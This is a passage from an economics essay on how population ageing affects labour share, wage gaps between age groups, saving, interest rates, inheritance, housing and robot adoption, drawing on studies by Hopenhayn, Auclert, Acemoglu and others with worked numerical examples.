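Goodhart and Pradhan also assume that demand for workers will stay strong, because retired people keep consuming after they stop producing. A counterargument published on VoxEU is that ageing economies invest less. A firm with fewer employees needs fewer desks and machines, and a shrinking town needs fewer new schools, so the people who would have built them have less work. Whether demand for workers falls by more or less than the workforce depends largely on how much people save and invest as they age, which also determines interest rates.

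### How slower workforce growth produces older firms

Slower growth of the workforce may also reduce the labour share by changing which firms people work for. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022), in *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, start from an identity:

rate of new firms = workforce growth − growth in average firm size + rate of closures.

Suppose the workforce grows by 2% a year, 8% of firms close each year, and the average firm stays the same size. For everyone to have a job, the number of new firms each year must then equal 10% of existing firms. If the workforce stops growing, 8% is enough. Existing firms cannot employ all the extra workers because each can profitably grow only so large, so new firms must employ most of them.

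In the United States, workforce growth has slowed by about 2 percentage points since the 1970s, but the startup rate fell by about 6 points between 1978 and 2014. Hopenhayn and colleagues attribute the difference to the ageing of firms. When fewer firms start, the typical firm becomes older. Older firms close less often, which accounts for roughly another 2 points, and they tend to be larger, which accounts for the remaining 2. The baby boom made the change more abrupt because many firms started when the boomers entered the workforce and then aged at the same time.

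The share of American firms more than ten years old rose from about 32% in 1986 to 48% in 2014. Between 1978 and 2014, the share of employees who worked for firms with at least 250 people rose from 51.6% to 57.3%.

Large firms usually pay out a smaller share of their value added as wages than small firms do. Hopenhayn and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that every firm needs a fixed number of overhead staff, such as managers and accountants, whatever its size. Suppose each firm has two overhead staff, every employee earns 1, and each of the other employees produces 1.6. A firm of 10 people then produces 12.8 and pays out 78% of it as wages. A firm of 100 produces 156.8 and pays out only 64%. If half of all employees work in each kind of firm, the labour share of the economy is 70.2%. If the large firms' share of employees rises to 70%, the labour share falls to 67.5%, although no firm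 has changed its pay.

In their full model, the labour share rises from 1940 to 1980, as many new firms start, and then falls as firms age. American data show a similar fall, which has since continued. The labour share reached 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026).

The explanation is more convincing for the decline in new firms than for the decline in the labour share. The rate of closures fell by only about a third as much as the rate of new firms, and firms of any given age closed about as often as before. If higher start-up costs or a slower spread of know-how were the main reason for fewer new firms, established firms should have become much better at surviving. For the labour share, Hopenhayn and colleagues build the effect of firm size on the share into their model, and cheaper machinery and competition from imports could have lowered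 the share over the same years. The model also implies that the average firm gained about 8 employees between 1978 and 2014, when it actually gained about 4.

If they are right, ageing affects the labour share in two opposing ways. Scarce workers can demand more from each employer, but more of them work for employers that pay out a smaller share of what they earn as wages. The shift towards these employers starts earlier, because it requires only slower workforce growth, which comes decades before the workforce shrinks. A similar shift may be under way in Japan. Ueda reports that some small firms unable to match rising wages have closed or merged, and that workers seem to be moving to more productive firms. This should raise workers' pay, but the labour share could still fall.

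### Why an older workforce looks more unequal

Earnings usually vary more among older workers than among younger ones. Two people who start the same job at 25 may earn almost the same, but by 55 one may run the department while the other has lost years of pay to illness or redundancy. Inequality can therefore rise as the workforce ages, even if the distribution of pay at each age doesn't change.

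For example, suppose half of younger workers earn 30 and half earn 50, while half of older workers earn 20 and half earn 60. Both groups earn 40 on average, but the Gini index of earnings is 0.125 among the young and 0.25 among the old. The index for the whole workforce depends on the proportion of younger and older workers.

| Older workers' share of the workforce | Gini index of all earnings |
|---|---|
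| 25% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.24 |

Older workers also tend to earn more than younger ones, and this gap adds most to inequality when the age groups are similar in size.

Some of the increase in inequality that Fukao and colleagues describe in Japan may therefore come from population ageing, without anyone's pay getting worse. Researchers can check this by recalculating the index with the age structure held constant. If the increase then disappears, it is not evidence against Goodhart and Pradhan, whose argument is about what scarce workers can earn. The increase still matters to governments, because more people reach old age with small pensions and little saved.

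### Older workers in senior jobs

In the United States, young workers' pay has fallen relative to older workers', even though ageing makes young workers scarcer and should have had the opposite effect. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) reports that full-time workers over 50 earned about 35% more per week than those under 30 in the late 1970s, and about 55% more in the early 2010s. Real weekly pay in 2024 was about 20% higher than in 1976 for the older group but only 5% higher for the younger.

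Bianchi and Paradisi attribute much of this to the limited number of senior posts. When managers retire later and the firm is not growing, their younger colleagues wait longer for promotion, even if the country is short of workers overall.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Countries for Old Men* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2025), which followed 29 million workers in 3.5 million Italian firms from 1985 to 2019. The pay gap between workers over 55 and those under 35 almost doubled. Between 1996 and 2019, the younger group's share of managerial jobs fell from 8% to 3%, while the older group's rose from 12% to 28%. About 78% of the growth in the pay gap came from older workers moving up the pay scale and younger ones moving down it, and the rest came from changes in what each level paid. Records from Germany and surveys from fourteen rich countries give similar results.

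To test whether older colleagues were the cause, Bianchi and Paradisi compared firms whose staff were about to age at different rates. A firm with many employees in their forties and few in their fifties will probably have many in their fifties ten years later, however its business performs. Where the share of workers aged 51 to 60 grew by one standard deviation more between 1995 and 2005, younger employees moved up the national pay scale by 0.6 percentile points less, a reduction of 36% relative to the average. These firms may already have been declining, which would also explain why they had hired few young people.

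Pension reforms provide a cleaner test, because governments raise the retirement age regardless of how any particular firm is doing. After an unexpected Italian reform forced some people to postpone retirement, their younger colleagues' wages grew more slowly, but only in firms with little room to expand. When the Netherlands raised its retirement age, reductions in colleagues' hours and earnings almost entirely offset the extra hours that older employees worked.

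Later retirement thus delays the gain that young workers might expect from belonging to a small generation. In the United States the pay gap has already narrowed, from 55% to 47% in 2024, as the oldest baby boomers left the best-paid jobs. Today's young workers may eventually get those jobs, but later than their parents did and after the years when they most needed the money for a home or children. The ageing of firms that Hopenhayn and colleagues describe adds to the problem, since promotion is most likely to stall in old, slow-growing firms.

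### Who gains from a shortage of carers

Demand for care grows faster than the retired population, because the need for care rises steeply after about age 75. Care also has to take place where the patient lives, so employers cannot move the work abroad. If scarcity reliably raised pay, carers should be among the first to benefit.

Makino finds that real hourly pay in Japan's government, education, and medical and nursing care services fell by 10.5% between 2010 and 2018. About 4 percentage points of the fall came from more part-time work and the rehiring of older people at low wages. The figure covers all of these services together, so pay in nursing care alone may have done better or worse.

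This is probably because the state pays for much of the care and sets its price. A construction company that is short of workers can charge its customers more and raise wages, but a nursing home with fixed fees cannot. It leaves posts empty, and relatives do the work unpaid. The low fees benefit taxpayers but hurt carers and families who cannot find a place.

Governments can also recruit carers from abroad, who may earn far more than they would at home even if local pay stays low. In 2019 Japan introduced a visa for workers in 14 industries with severe shortages. Makino worried that letting people stay on it indefinitely would hold down wages while the government was officially trying to raise them.

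## Saving, asset returns and inheritance in ageing societies

### Why ageing can add to wealth

Land was cheap after the Black Death because the plague had killed buyers as well as owners. In an ageing society, owners live longer, so they keep their houses, shares and pension funds for more years, and there are more of them relative to workers. Wealth can therefore grow faster than income even if average wealth at each age stays the same.

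Suppose each worker earns 50,000 a year and owns 200,000, while each retired person owns 400,000. With three workers for every retired person, total wealth is 6.7 times yearly earnings. With 1.5 workers, the ratio rises by 40% to 9.3, even though nobody saves more than before.

Longer lives can also change how much people save. Someone who wants to spend 20,000 a year from savings needs 300,000 for a retirement of 15 years and 500,000 for one of 25 years, ignoring interest. Later retirement or a more generous state pension reduces the amount they need to save.

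### The ratio of wealth to income

The economist Thomas Piketty made a simple formula for the long run widely known:

wealth-to-income ratio = saving rate ÷ growth rate.

The ratio is the value of all private wealth divided by one year's national income. Zucman, in *Global Inequality and Growth*, derives the formula by following wealth from one year to the next. Write W for wealth, Y for income, s for the share of income saved and g for the growth rate. Next year's wealth is W + sY, and next year's income is Y(1 + g). If β is the ratio W/Y, then

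next year's β = (β + s)/(1 + g),

which stops changing when β = s/g.

A country that saves 10% of its income, and whose total income grows by 2.5% a year, eventually has wealth worth 4 years' income. If growth slows to 1.5%, the ratio rises to 6.7. Total income growth is roughly the growth of the workforce plus the growth of output per worker, so it would slow this much if a workforce that used to grow by 1% a year stopped growing. But the ratio would rise slowly, taking about 47 years to get halfway from 4 to 6.7.

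*Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2014) finds that the ratio of wealth to income rose from 2 or 3 in 1970 to between 4 and 6 in 2010 in the countries studied, close to the 6 or 7 of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe. It attributes the rise partly to slower growth of population and productivity and partly to a recovery in asset prices, which the formula s/g (the saving rate divided by the growth rate) leaves out. *Assessing Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism* (Madsen, Minniti and Venturini, 2017) also finds a significant relationship between the ratio and s/g in rich countries from 1870 to 2010.

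The formula's weak point is its fixed saving rate. In *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, Krusell and Smith (2014) object that this rate is net, meaning what remains after a country has replaced worn-out buildings and machines. The more capital a country has, the more it must replace. If capital loses 5% of its value each year, a country with net saving of 10% must set aside 25% of its total output when growth is 2.5%, and 55% when growth is 0.5%. The share approaches 100% as growth approaches zero, and people would surely save less before then. In *Savings and growth in neoclassical growth models*, Alvarez-Cuadrado (2019) replies that saving need not fall when growth slows. In standard models, whether it rises or falls depends on how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another.

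The formula also omits returns, which fall as capital accumulates. If owners receive 30% of national income, they earn 7.5% a year on wealth worth 4 years' income, but only 4.5% on wealth worth 6.7 years' income. Holding their share at 30% assumes an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1, so owners have much more wealth relative to national income but receive no larger share of that income.

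### How far ageing may lower returns

Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2024), in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*, estimate the effect of ageing while letting both saving and returns adjust. They first do the same kind of calculation as in the example of workers and retired people, using surveys from 25 countries of what people own and earn at each age. If those age patterns and today's returns continued, population change alone between 2016 and 2100 would raise the ratio of wealth to GDP by 19% in Sweden, 30% in Japan, 32% in the United States, 57% in China and 75% in India. In the United States, about two-thirds of the increase comes from having more people at the ages when they own most, and the rest from having fewer at the ages when they earn most.

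The average increase across these countries is 37%, but firms and governments would not supply that many more assets at today's returns. Returns therefore fall until the wealth people want to hold matches what is available. In the main estimate, a fall of one percentage point reduces the wealth people want by about 21% and increases the supply of assets by about 8%, because firms use more capital when it is cheaper. In the logarithmic units that economists use for such sums, an increase of 37% counts as 32, so returns fall by

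32 ÷ (21 + 8) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

Wealth rises by only about 9% relative to GDP. Ageing therefore reduces the return on wealth substantially but increases the amount of wealth modestly. In a fuller model, in which people leave bequests, retire later and face changing taxes and pensions, returns fall by 1.2 percentage points and wealth rises by 13%. Under other plausible assumptions about how readily people postpone spending and how easily capital replaces labour, returns fall by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

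By the same method, population ageing can explain half of the fall in returns between 1950 and 2016, but only 15% of the increase in wealth. Most of the rise in wealth in recent decades must therefore have had other causes, such as more expensive housing and higher profit margins.

### Will retired people run down their savings?

*Demographics will reverse three multi-decade global trends* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2017) argues that ageing will raise interest rates because it reduces desired saving more than desired investment. Retired people produce little but consume as much as before or more, largely because of medical care. Workers do not save enough to cover this, because they expect the state to pay for much of it. China's large savings, which helped to push down interest rates around the world, should also shrink as the country ages.

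They argue that investment will hold up better than saving. Old people tend to stay in the family home, so young people need new houses. Firms that are short of workers buy machines. If people want to invest more than others want to save, interest rates have to rise until the two are equal.

A similar forecast, the "asset market meltdown" hypothesis, was popular in the 1990s, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Under this hypothesis, retired baby boomers would sell their assets to a smaller generation and prices would collapse.

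Auclert and his co-authors accept that saving will fall. If people continue to save as they do now at each age, saving as a share of GDP falls in 24 of their 25 countries, including by 4 percentage points in Japan and 5.7 in Italy, and rises only in Germany. But an economy with fewer new workers to house and equip also needs less saving. Under the formula, a country that saves 10% of its income and grows by 2.5% a year has wealth worth 4 years' income. If its saving falls to 7% and its growth to 1.5%, its wealth rises to 4.7 years' income.

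The disagreement therefore comes down to investment. To keep capital at 4 years' income, that country needed net investment of 10% of its income when it grew by 2.5%, but needs only 6% when it grows by 1.5%. With saving at 7%, more saving is left over after this investment than before. Interest rates would rise only if new houses and labour-saving machines absorbed more than an extra 1% of national income every year. Goodhart and Pradhan give reasons why investment might stay high, but they don't estimate whether it would be high enough.

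Old people also spend their wealth more slowly than the forecast of higher interest rates seems to require. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that Americans put little of their wealth into annuities, which pay an income for life but usually leave nothing to heirs. Most could cheaply buy more lifetime income by claiming their state pension later, but on average they don't. They apparently keep the money for their heirs or for costs at the end of life. It is uncertain whether the next generation will do the same. The projections assume that people now aged 30 will own as much at 75, relative to incomes at the time, as today's 75-year-olds do, which may not hold if they buy homes later or never.

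### Income inequality as a cause of low interest rates

A third group of economists doubts that ageing had much to do with the fall in interest rates. Mian, Straub and Sufi, in *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, compare Americans born in the same years, so age cannot explain the differences in saving. The top tenth by income saved 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else. Their share of total income was almost 15 percentage points higher in 2019 than before 1980. As a result, they saved an extra 3 to 3.5% of national income each year after 1995, equivalent to 30 to 40% of all private saving. The other nine-tenths saved less than before.

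Saving rates differ little between workers of different ages, so the baby boomers cannot have added much to saving just by reaching middle age. Interest rates also kept falling in the 2010s as the boomers began to retire, although the baby-boom explanation implies that they should have risen. Mian and his co-authors point out that most Americans did not save more, which is a problem for the idea that people saved more because they expected to live longer.

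The dispute is partly about what to measure. Mian and colleagues measure how much people add to their wealth each year, while Auclert and colleagues measure how much wealth people want to hold. A retired couple who own 400,000 and neither save nor spend it contribute nothing to this year's saving, but they keep 400,000 of assets off the market. As the number of such couples grows, buyers compete harder for the remaining assets. The amount of wealth people want to hold is the better guide to the long run, because slow growth by itself reduces the saving needed to maintain a given amount of wealth.

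Ludwig Straub worked on both studies, and the later one finds that each cause had a large effect. It estimates that the average real return on American assets fell by about two percentage points between the 1950s and 2024, to 4.2%. Over the same period, wealth rose by about 300% of GDP, to 637%. The table shows how much each change contributed to the movement in returns.

| Change in the United States, 1950–2024 | Effect on returns, percentage points |
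|---|---|
| Ageing and slower population growth | −1.6 |
| Slower productivity growth | −1.3 |
| Higher income inequality | −0.9 |
| Foreign purchases of American assets | −0.7 |
| Higher risk premium | +0.3 |
| Government debt | +0.2 |
| More generous state pensions | +0.5 |
| Higher profits and a lower labour share | +1.5 |

State pensions raised returns because people with a pension need less wealth of their own. Higher profits also raised returns, by making companies more valuable and so giving savers more assets to buy.

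Inequality affects returns with a delay, because people who were highly paid in their thirties accumulate most of their wealth decades later. Its effect could therefore keep growing even if the distribution of pay stopped changing. This effect also complicates forecasts of levelling, because if scarce labour made incomes more equal, the rich would save less and some of the downward pressure on returns would disappear. Goodhart and Pradhan consider this another reason to expect higher interest rates.

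### Government debt and the recent rise in interest rates

Ageing may also lead governments to borrow more, which gives savers more bonds to hold. Auclert and colleagues project that ageing in the United States will increase the assets people want to own by 220% of GDP between 2024 and 2100. Over the same period, the cost of public pensions and health care rises from 11% to nearly 20% of GDP. If the government borrowed to pay for all of this, its debt would grow by more than 500% of GDP, and interest rates would have to rise to attract enough lenders.

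Savers could absorb enough government debt for it to settle at about 250% of GDP without pushing up interest rates, provided that the government eventually raised taxes or cut spending by at least 10% of GDP a year. If investors came to value government bonds less as the supply grew, the limit would be about 180%.

Goodhart and Pradhan now put most of their emphasis on public debt too. Their 2017 paper relied heavily on households saving less, but their new book, *The Unanchored Central Banker* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2026), argues that government borrowing will more than offset any increase in household saving. Goodhart explained in a Financial Times interview, *Demography is going to make life worse and worse and worse*, that public finances had deteriorated far more than he and Pradhan had expected. The new argument is stronger because it does not depend on retired people spending their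 savings quickly. However, it makes the path of interest rates depend on government decisions, which cannot be predicted from population projections.

Interest rates have risen, as Goodhart and Pradhan predicted. A 2026 commentary published by Haver Analytics, a data firm, shows that inflation-adjusted yields on the government debt of advanced economies fell for four decades, reached a record low during the inflation of 2022 and are now at their highest since before the financial crisis. This does not show that ageing was the cause, since the commentary points to heavy investment in energy and data centres. Government bonds are only a small part of wealth, so their yield can rise while the average return on houses, shares and bonds together does not.

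### Who gains when returns fall

Suppose a flat brings in 20,000 a year in rent. If the return investors accept falls from 4% to 3%, the flat's value rises from 500,000 to 667,000. An owner who lives off the rent is no better off, because the rent has not changed. An owner who sells the flat to move somewhere cheaper gains 167,000. A young worker who wants to buy it, or who wants a pension of 20,000 a year from savings, needs 167,000 more.

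A fall in returns therefore benefits people about to sell assets, who are mostly old, at the expense of people who have yet to buy them, who are mostly young. Among people of the same age, those who own houses or shares see their prices rise, while those with money in a savings account just earn less interest. Since richer households own most of the shares and rented property, the Gini index of wealth can rise even if nobody's rent or wage changes. Goodhart and Pradhan think falling yields increased wealth inequality in this way after 1980. If the extra capital also makes workers more productive, as in the usual model of ageing, incomes could become more equal while wealth becomes less equal.

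Over several generations, the gap between the return on wealth and the growth rate matters more than the return alone. Piketty and Zucman show that in a wide range of models, a wider gap makes wealth and inheritance larger and more concentrated. For example, if a family earns 4% a year on its fortune and spends a quarter of that return, the fortune grows by 3% a year. If average incomes grow by 2.5% a year, the fortune grows 16% relative to them over thirty years. If they grow by only 1.5%, it grows 55% relative to them.

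Piketty and Zucman therefore think slower population growth could make wealth more concentrated. Goodhart and Pradhan reject the gap between returns and growth as an explanation of past inequality, and they expect inequality to fall. But ageing lowers both returns and growth. World population was growing by about 1.25% a year when Goodhart and Pradhan wrote in 2017, and the UN projects a slight decline by 2100, so total growth would be roughly 1.3 points lower if productivity growth did not change. The estimated fall in returns is 1.1 to 1.2 points. On these figures the gap would hardly change, so ageing would do little through this channel to preserve or erode old fortunes.

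### Smaller families and larger inheritances

If every couple has one child instead of three, each heir receives three times as much, but inheritances do not become more unequal. Suppose half of all couples leave 100,000 and the other half leave 500,000. The richer heirs receive five times as much as the poorer ones whether each couple has three children or one. The ratio changes only if rich and poor families differ in size.

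| Children per couple | Heir of the smaller estate | Heir of the larger estate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in both families | 33,000 | 167,000 | 5 |
| One in both families | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 |
| Three in the poorer, one in the richer | 33,000 | 500,000 | 15 |
| One in the poorer, three in the richer | 100,000 | 167,000 | 1.7 |

Larger inheritances can still increase inequality, because they make up a larger share of heirs' total resources. If each heir earns a million over a lifetime, the richer heir's total resources exceed the poorer one's by 13% when both come from families of three children, and by 36% when both are only children. Higher wages would reduce this gap, so the effect on inequality depends partly on whether labour scarcity raises pay.

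Annual inheritances as a share of national income equal the wealth-to-income ratio multiplied by the share of adults who die that year and by their average wealth relative to that of all adults. If wealth equals 6 years of national income, 1.2% of adults die each year and they own twice the average, inheritances amount to about 14% of national income. Piketty estimated in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Inheritance* (2011) that the flow in France was 20 to 25% of national income in the nineteenth century, less than 5% in 1950 and about 15% by 2010. Longer lives postpone inheritances at first, but the flow grows again when large generations reach their eighties.

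Bigger inheritances also increase demand for assets. In Auclert and colleagues' global model, with returns unchanged, the extra wealth people want to hold rises from 38% to about 52% when heirs are allowed to receive more as families shrink.

Childlessness can concentrate wealth or disperse it. If two brothers own 300,000 each and only one has a child, that child may inherit 600,000. A childless person may instead divide an estate among several nieces and nephews or leave it to charity.

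Marriage also affects how inherited wealth is distributed. If equal numbers of people inherit 100,000 and 500,000 and they marry at random, half of all couples combine a small inheritance with a large one, and the Gini index of inheritances falls from 0.33 among individuals to 0.25 among couples. If heirs marry only people who inherit the same amount, it stays at 0.33. In a society of only children, each marriage merges two whole estates. The property of four couples can pass to two couples in the next generation, one couple in the second and a single person in the third, whereas larger families would divide it again each generation.

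People who inherit at sixty have usually bought a home, or failed to buy one, long before. Wealthy parents can avoid the delay by giving money earlier, so late inheritance is mainly a problem for children whose parents cannot afford to do so. Long lives also bring care costs, which take a larger proportion of small estates. If care costs 80,000, an estate of 100,000 shrinks to 20,000 and one of 500,000 shrinks to 420,000. The larger estate goes from 5 times the size of the smaller one to 21 times.

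Inheritances reduce wealth inequality at first, at least in Sweden. *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (Adrian Nekoei and David Seim, 2023) used Swedish administrative records to follow heirs over time. Richer heirs inherit more money, but poorer heirs inherit more relative to what they already own. If two people own 20,000 and 500,000 and then inherit 30,000 and 200,000, the richer one goes from owning 25 times as much to owning 14 times as much. Within about a decade, however, the effect reversed, because the average heir had used up the inheritance while wealthy heirs kept theirs almost intact. After the Black Death, by contrast, poorer families had both cheap property and higher wages, which may have made it easier for them to keep what they acquired.

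### Houses in a shrinking country

Much of what people inherit is housing, and its value depends on its location. A falling population does not immediately reduce the number of homes people need. In a town of 1,000 people with an average household of 2.5, residents need 400 homes. If the population falls to 900 and the average household shrinks to 2 because more widows and widowers live alone, they need 450.

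Ageing seems to direct savings towards housing. In *Housing over Capital*, Zhou (2025) compares countries using only the part of ageing that earlier population patterns had already determined, so recent economic conditions could not have caused it. Where populations aged more, housing became a larger share of national wealth and productive capital a smaller one. This weakens one of the main reasons to expect ageing to raise wages, because putting savings into houses rather than machines and workplaces does not necessarily make workers more productive.

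When old owners die, their homes come onto the market. Houses last for decades and cannot be moved when people leave, so in a place with few buyers their prices can fall far below the cost of building them. Japan's government counted about 9 million vacant homes, including holiday homes and flats waiting for tenants, in its 2023 Housing and Land Survey. This was a record 13.8% of all homes. More than a fifth of homes were empty in the prefectures of Wakayama and Tokushima, compared with about 11% in Tokyo.

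Some inherited property in Japan is worth less than nothing, because the owner has to pay taxes and maintenance on land that no one will buy. Since 2023 heirs have been able to pay the state to take such land, but only after clearing any buildings from it.

In the same year, the average price of a new flat in Tokyo's 23 central wards passed 100 million yen for the first time, according to the Real Estate Economic Institute, a Japanese research firm. Young people move to Tokyo for work, which supports demand there while other regions lose buyers. Low interest rates, higher building costs and foreign investors also pushed up prices, so population movements explain only part of the gap.

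Two only children can therefore inherit similar houses worth very different amounts if one house is in Tokyo and the other is in a village that is losing its population. Cheap rural houses help people who can work remotely or who have a pension, but most young workers have to buy or rent near an employer, where housing is scarce. A labourer who bought cheap land after the Black Death could grow food on it or let it, whereas a cheap house in a village without jobs or tenants provides a place to live but no income for buying anything more.

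## How a shortage of workers leads firms to automate

Firms that cannot find enough workers can raise pay, turn customers away or buy machines. After the Black Death, technology changed too slowly for machines to matter much. Today, machines could limit how much workers gain from a labour shortage, because higher wages make it more profitable to replace them.

### Why scarce labour might speed up invention

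The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Thirty years later the historian H. J. Habakkuk applied this idea to the nineteenth century, arguing that American manufacturers adopted labour-saving machinery faster than British ones because workers were scarcer in America. Robert Allen has since argued that Britain industrialised first because its own wages were high.

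The elasticity of substitution describes how firms choose among methods that already exist. Hicks and Habakkuk made the stronger claim that a shortage of workers also changes which methods people invent.

A shortage of workers can encourage firms to buy machines that replace workers, but it can also discourage the development of technology that makes workers more productive. Suppose a packing machine costs 50,000 a year and does the work of two packers. A firm keeps the packers at a wage of 22,000 a year, but buys the machine if a shortage raises the wage to 27,000. Now suppose a company could provide software that makes each packer 1,000 a year more productive, at a total cost of 900,000 a year. The software is worth providing in an industry with 1,000 packers, but not if a shortage leaves only 800.

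In 2010, Daron Acemoglu set out a general condition for Habakkuk's argument to hold. Scarce labour speeds up innovation if the technology is labour-saving, but slows it if the technology complements labour, so that improving it makes an additional worker more valuable. The argument therefore works only if the machines of the period mostly replaced workers.

Invention can even push the relative price of a scarce input below its level before the shortage. When the American Civil War cut cotton exports to Britain, inventors developed machines suited to Indian cotton. The economist Walker Hanlon found that these machines more than reversed the initial rise in the price of American cotton relative to Indian cotton, in a study described in *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021). In principle, invention could lower the relative wages of scarce workers in the same way.

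### When fewer young workers raise total output

Acemoglu and colleagues base their 2026 study of falling birth rates on this condition. In their model, young workers, older workers and capital produce a country's output. They assume that older workers are skilled and do different work from the young, such as management. A single company develops new technology and sells the machines that contain it.

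The company keeps improving its technology until a further improvement would earn no more than it costs. When young workers become scarce, machines that can do their work are more valuable, so the company develops the technology further.

Output falls because there are fewer workers, but the better technology makes up some or all of the loss. For small changes,

percentage change in output = s × (1 − m/d) × percentage change in the number of young workers.

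Here s is the share of output that young workers receive. A 1% improvement in technology reduces an additional young worker's contribution to output by m% and the benefit of further improvement by d%.

Suppose young workers receive 40% of output and their number falls by 10%. With unchanged technology, output falls by 4%. If m is half of d, new technology limits the fall to 2%. If m equals d, output stays the same, and if m is one and a half times d, output rises by 2%. Output therefore rises when m exceeds d, which happens when machines are close substitutes for young workers and the benefits of automation do not run out quickly.

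In the model, firms do not automate as much as would raise output before the shortage, because developers receive only part of the value their technology creates and so stop developing it too early. A shortage of workers acts like a subsidy, pushing development closer to the best level for the economy. If developers received the full value, a country with fewer workers would always have less left over after paying for its technology.

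Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that the productivity gains from automation go to capital and to older, skilled workers, because both complement the new machines while young workers compete with them. Scarcity raises young workers' pay, but automation reverses part of the increase. The gain for older workers follows partly from the model's assumption that everyone over a certain age is skilled. In practice, a 58-year-old cleaner may gain nothing from a robot in a car factory.

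### Ageing and industrial robots

An international industry federation's counts of robots allow a direct test of whether scarcity of workers leads to automation. In 2014 there were 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers in the United States, 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. The other three countries were also ageing faster than the United States.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. They chose this dividing line because Americans become much less likely to do manual production work in their fifties. They also included expected ageing up to 2025, because a robot lasts about 12 years and firms have to plan ahead when they buy one.

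A country whose ratio rose by 10 points more than another's added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Ageing alone accounts for roughly 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. If the United States had aged as fast as Germany, the gap between them would have been half as large.

Countries with many robots might also attract fewer young immigrants, in which case automation would cause ageing rather than the reverse. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used only the ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and the effect was at least as large. Ageing was also associated with other automatic machinery, but not with computers or hand-operated machine tools. This suggests that firms in ageing countries were replacing production workers rather than just investing more in all kinds of equipment.

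The industry figures also fit this explanation. Where ageing was 10 points greater, chemical and pharmaceutical firms, which relied heavily on workers under 56, installed an extra 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year. Textile firms, which relied on them less, installed only an extra 0.05.

The results most relevant to inequality concern the labour share. In 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, a 10-point increase in ageing was associated with a fall of about 3 points in the average industry's labour share. The fall was roughly 6 or 7 points larger in cars, electronics, machinery and chemicals, which the Boston Consulting Group had identified as the industries most suited to robots. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo ranked industries by how much of their work robots could do, their estimate of the additional fall was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So the evidence that the labour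 share fell most where automation was easiest is only moderately strong.

Ageing had the opposite effect in industries that relied heavily on workers under 56 but were no easier to automate than others. The labour share held up better there, as one would expect if firms had to pay more for workers they could not replace. Whether scarcity helps workers as a group may therefore depend on how easily their industry can automate.

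Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at American local labour markets that were more exposed to robots for reasons other than ageing. Wages and employment there fell mainly among people aged 35 to 54. In their model, though, the effect on wages depends on why firms buy robots. When a country introduces robots because its own workers are scarce, those workers' wages never fall below their starting level, because the high wage made the robots worth buying. But once engineers in Germany or Japan have developed a robot, firms can also install it in countries with plenty of workers, and wages there can fall. Ageing in one country could therefore increase inequality in another.

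### Birth rates and growth since 1950

Robots are a small part of the economy, so Acemoglu and colleagues studied how fewer births affect output as a whole. They compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970, when those babies were starting work, to 2020. They used birth rates rather than the number of workers because migrants tend to move to places that are growing.

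A country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had GDP per working-age adult about 27 log points higher by 2020 than its starting income and population would predict. The estimate in the main table, which covers 107 countries, is 23 log points. Log points slightly understate large percentage increases, so this is an increase of 26%. In 1950 the United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico. If the estimate is right, that difference explains about three-quarters of the gap between the two countries' later growth rates.

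They did the same for 722 commuting zones, groups of American counties where most residents both live and work. For these they used average weekly wages, adjusted for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. The table shows the difference associated with a birth rate one point lower, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. The full set of controls includes earlier education, urbanisation and region and, for commuting zones, the importance of manufacturing and farming.

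| Comparison | Basic estimate, log points | With all controls, log points |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, GDP per working-age adult, 1970–2020 | 23 (1 to 45) | 4 (−20 to 28) |
| Countries, over two 25-year periods | 22 (12 to 32) | 11 (−1 to 23) |
| US commuting zones, average wage, 1960–2020 | 15 (7 to 23) | 7 (3 to 11) |

The timing supports a link with the supply of workers. Birth rates had no clear relationship with income until the babies reached working age. The gap in GDP per working-age adult then widened to 22 log points after 20 years and 29 after 40.

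Total GDP did not detectably change, so some of the gain in GDP per adult comes from dividing output among fewer adults. Thirty years after the smaller generation started work, the working-age population was about 16 log points smaller. If total output was the same, output per adult must have been about 16 log points higher. It is surprising that a country could lose so many workers without producing less.

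Since workers receive about 60% of income, a fall of 16 log points in their number should have reduced GDP by about 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 log points. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that total factor productivity, the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rose by about 15 log points over the same period, more than offsetting the loss. Capital also increased, whereas standard growth models predict that it shrinks along with the workforce. But because total factor productivity is a residual, it would also include gains from better government or the discovery of oil.

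Patents are a more specific sign of automation, though an indirect one, because firms often use machines invented in other countries. Where the birth rate was one point lower, the share of patents in computing and communications was about 10 points higher in the comparison across countries and 14 points higher in the comparison across commuting zones. The share of patents for automation also appeared to rise by 7 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

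Acemoglu and his co-authors found little support for other explanations. Women did not join the workforce faster where birth rates had been lower. Young adults in American areas with lower birth rates were more likely to have a college degree, but this would explain only about 1.5 log points of a wage gain of more than 10.

### Was it really the birth rate?

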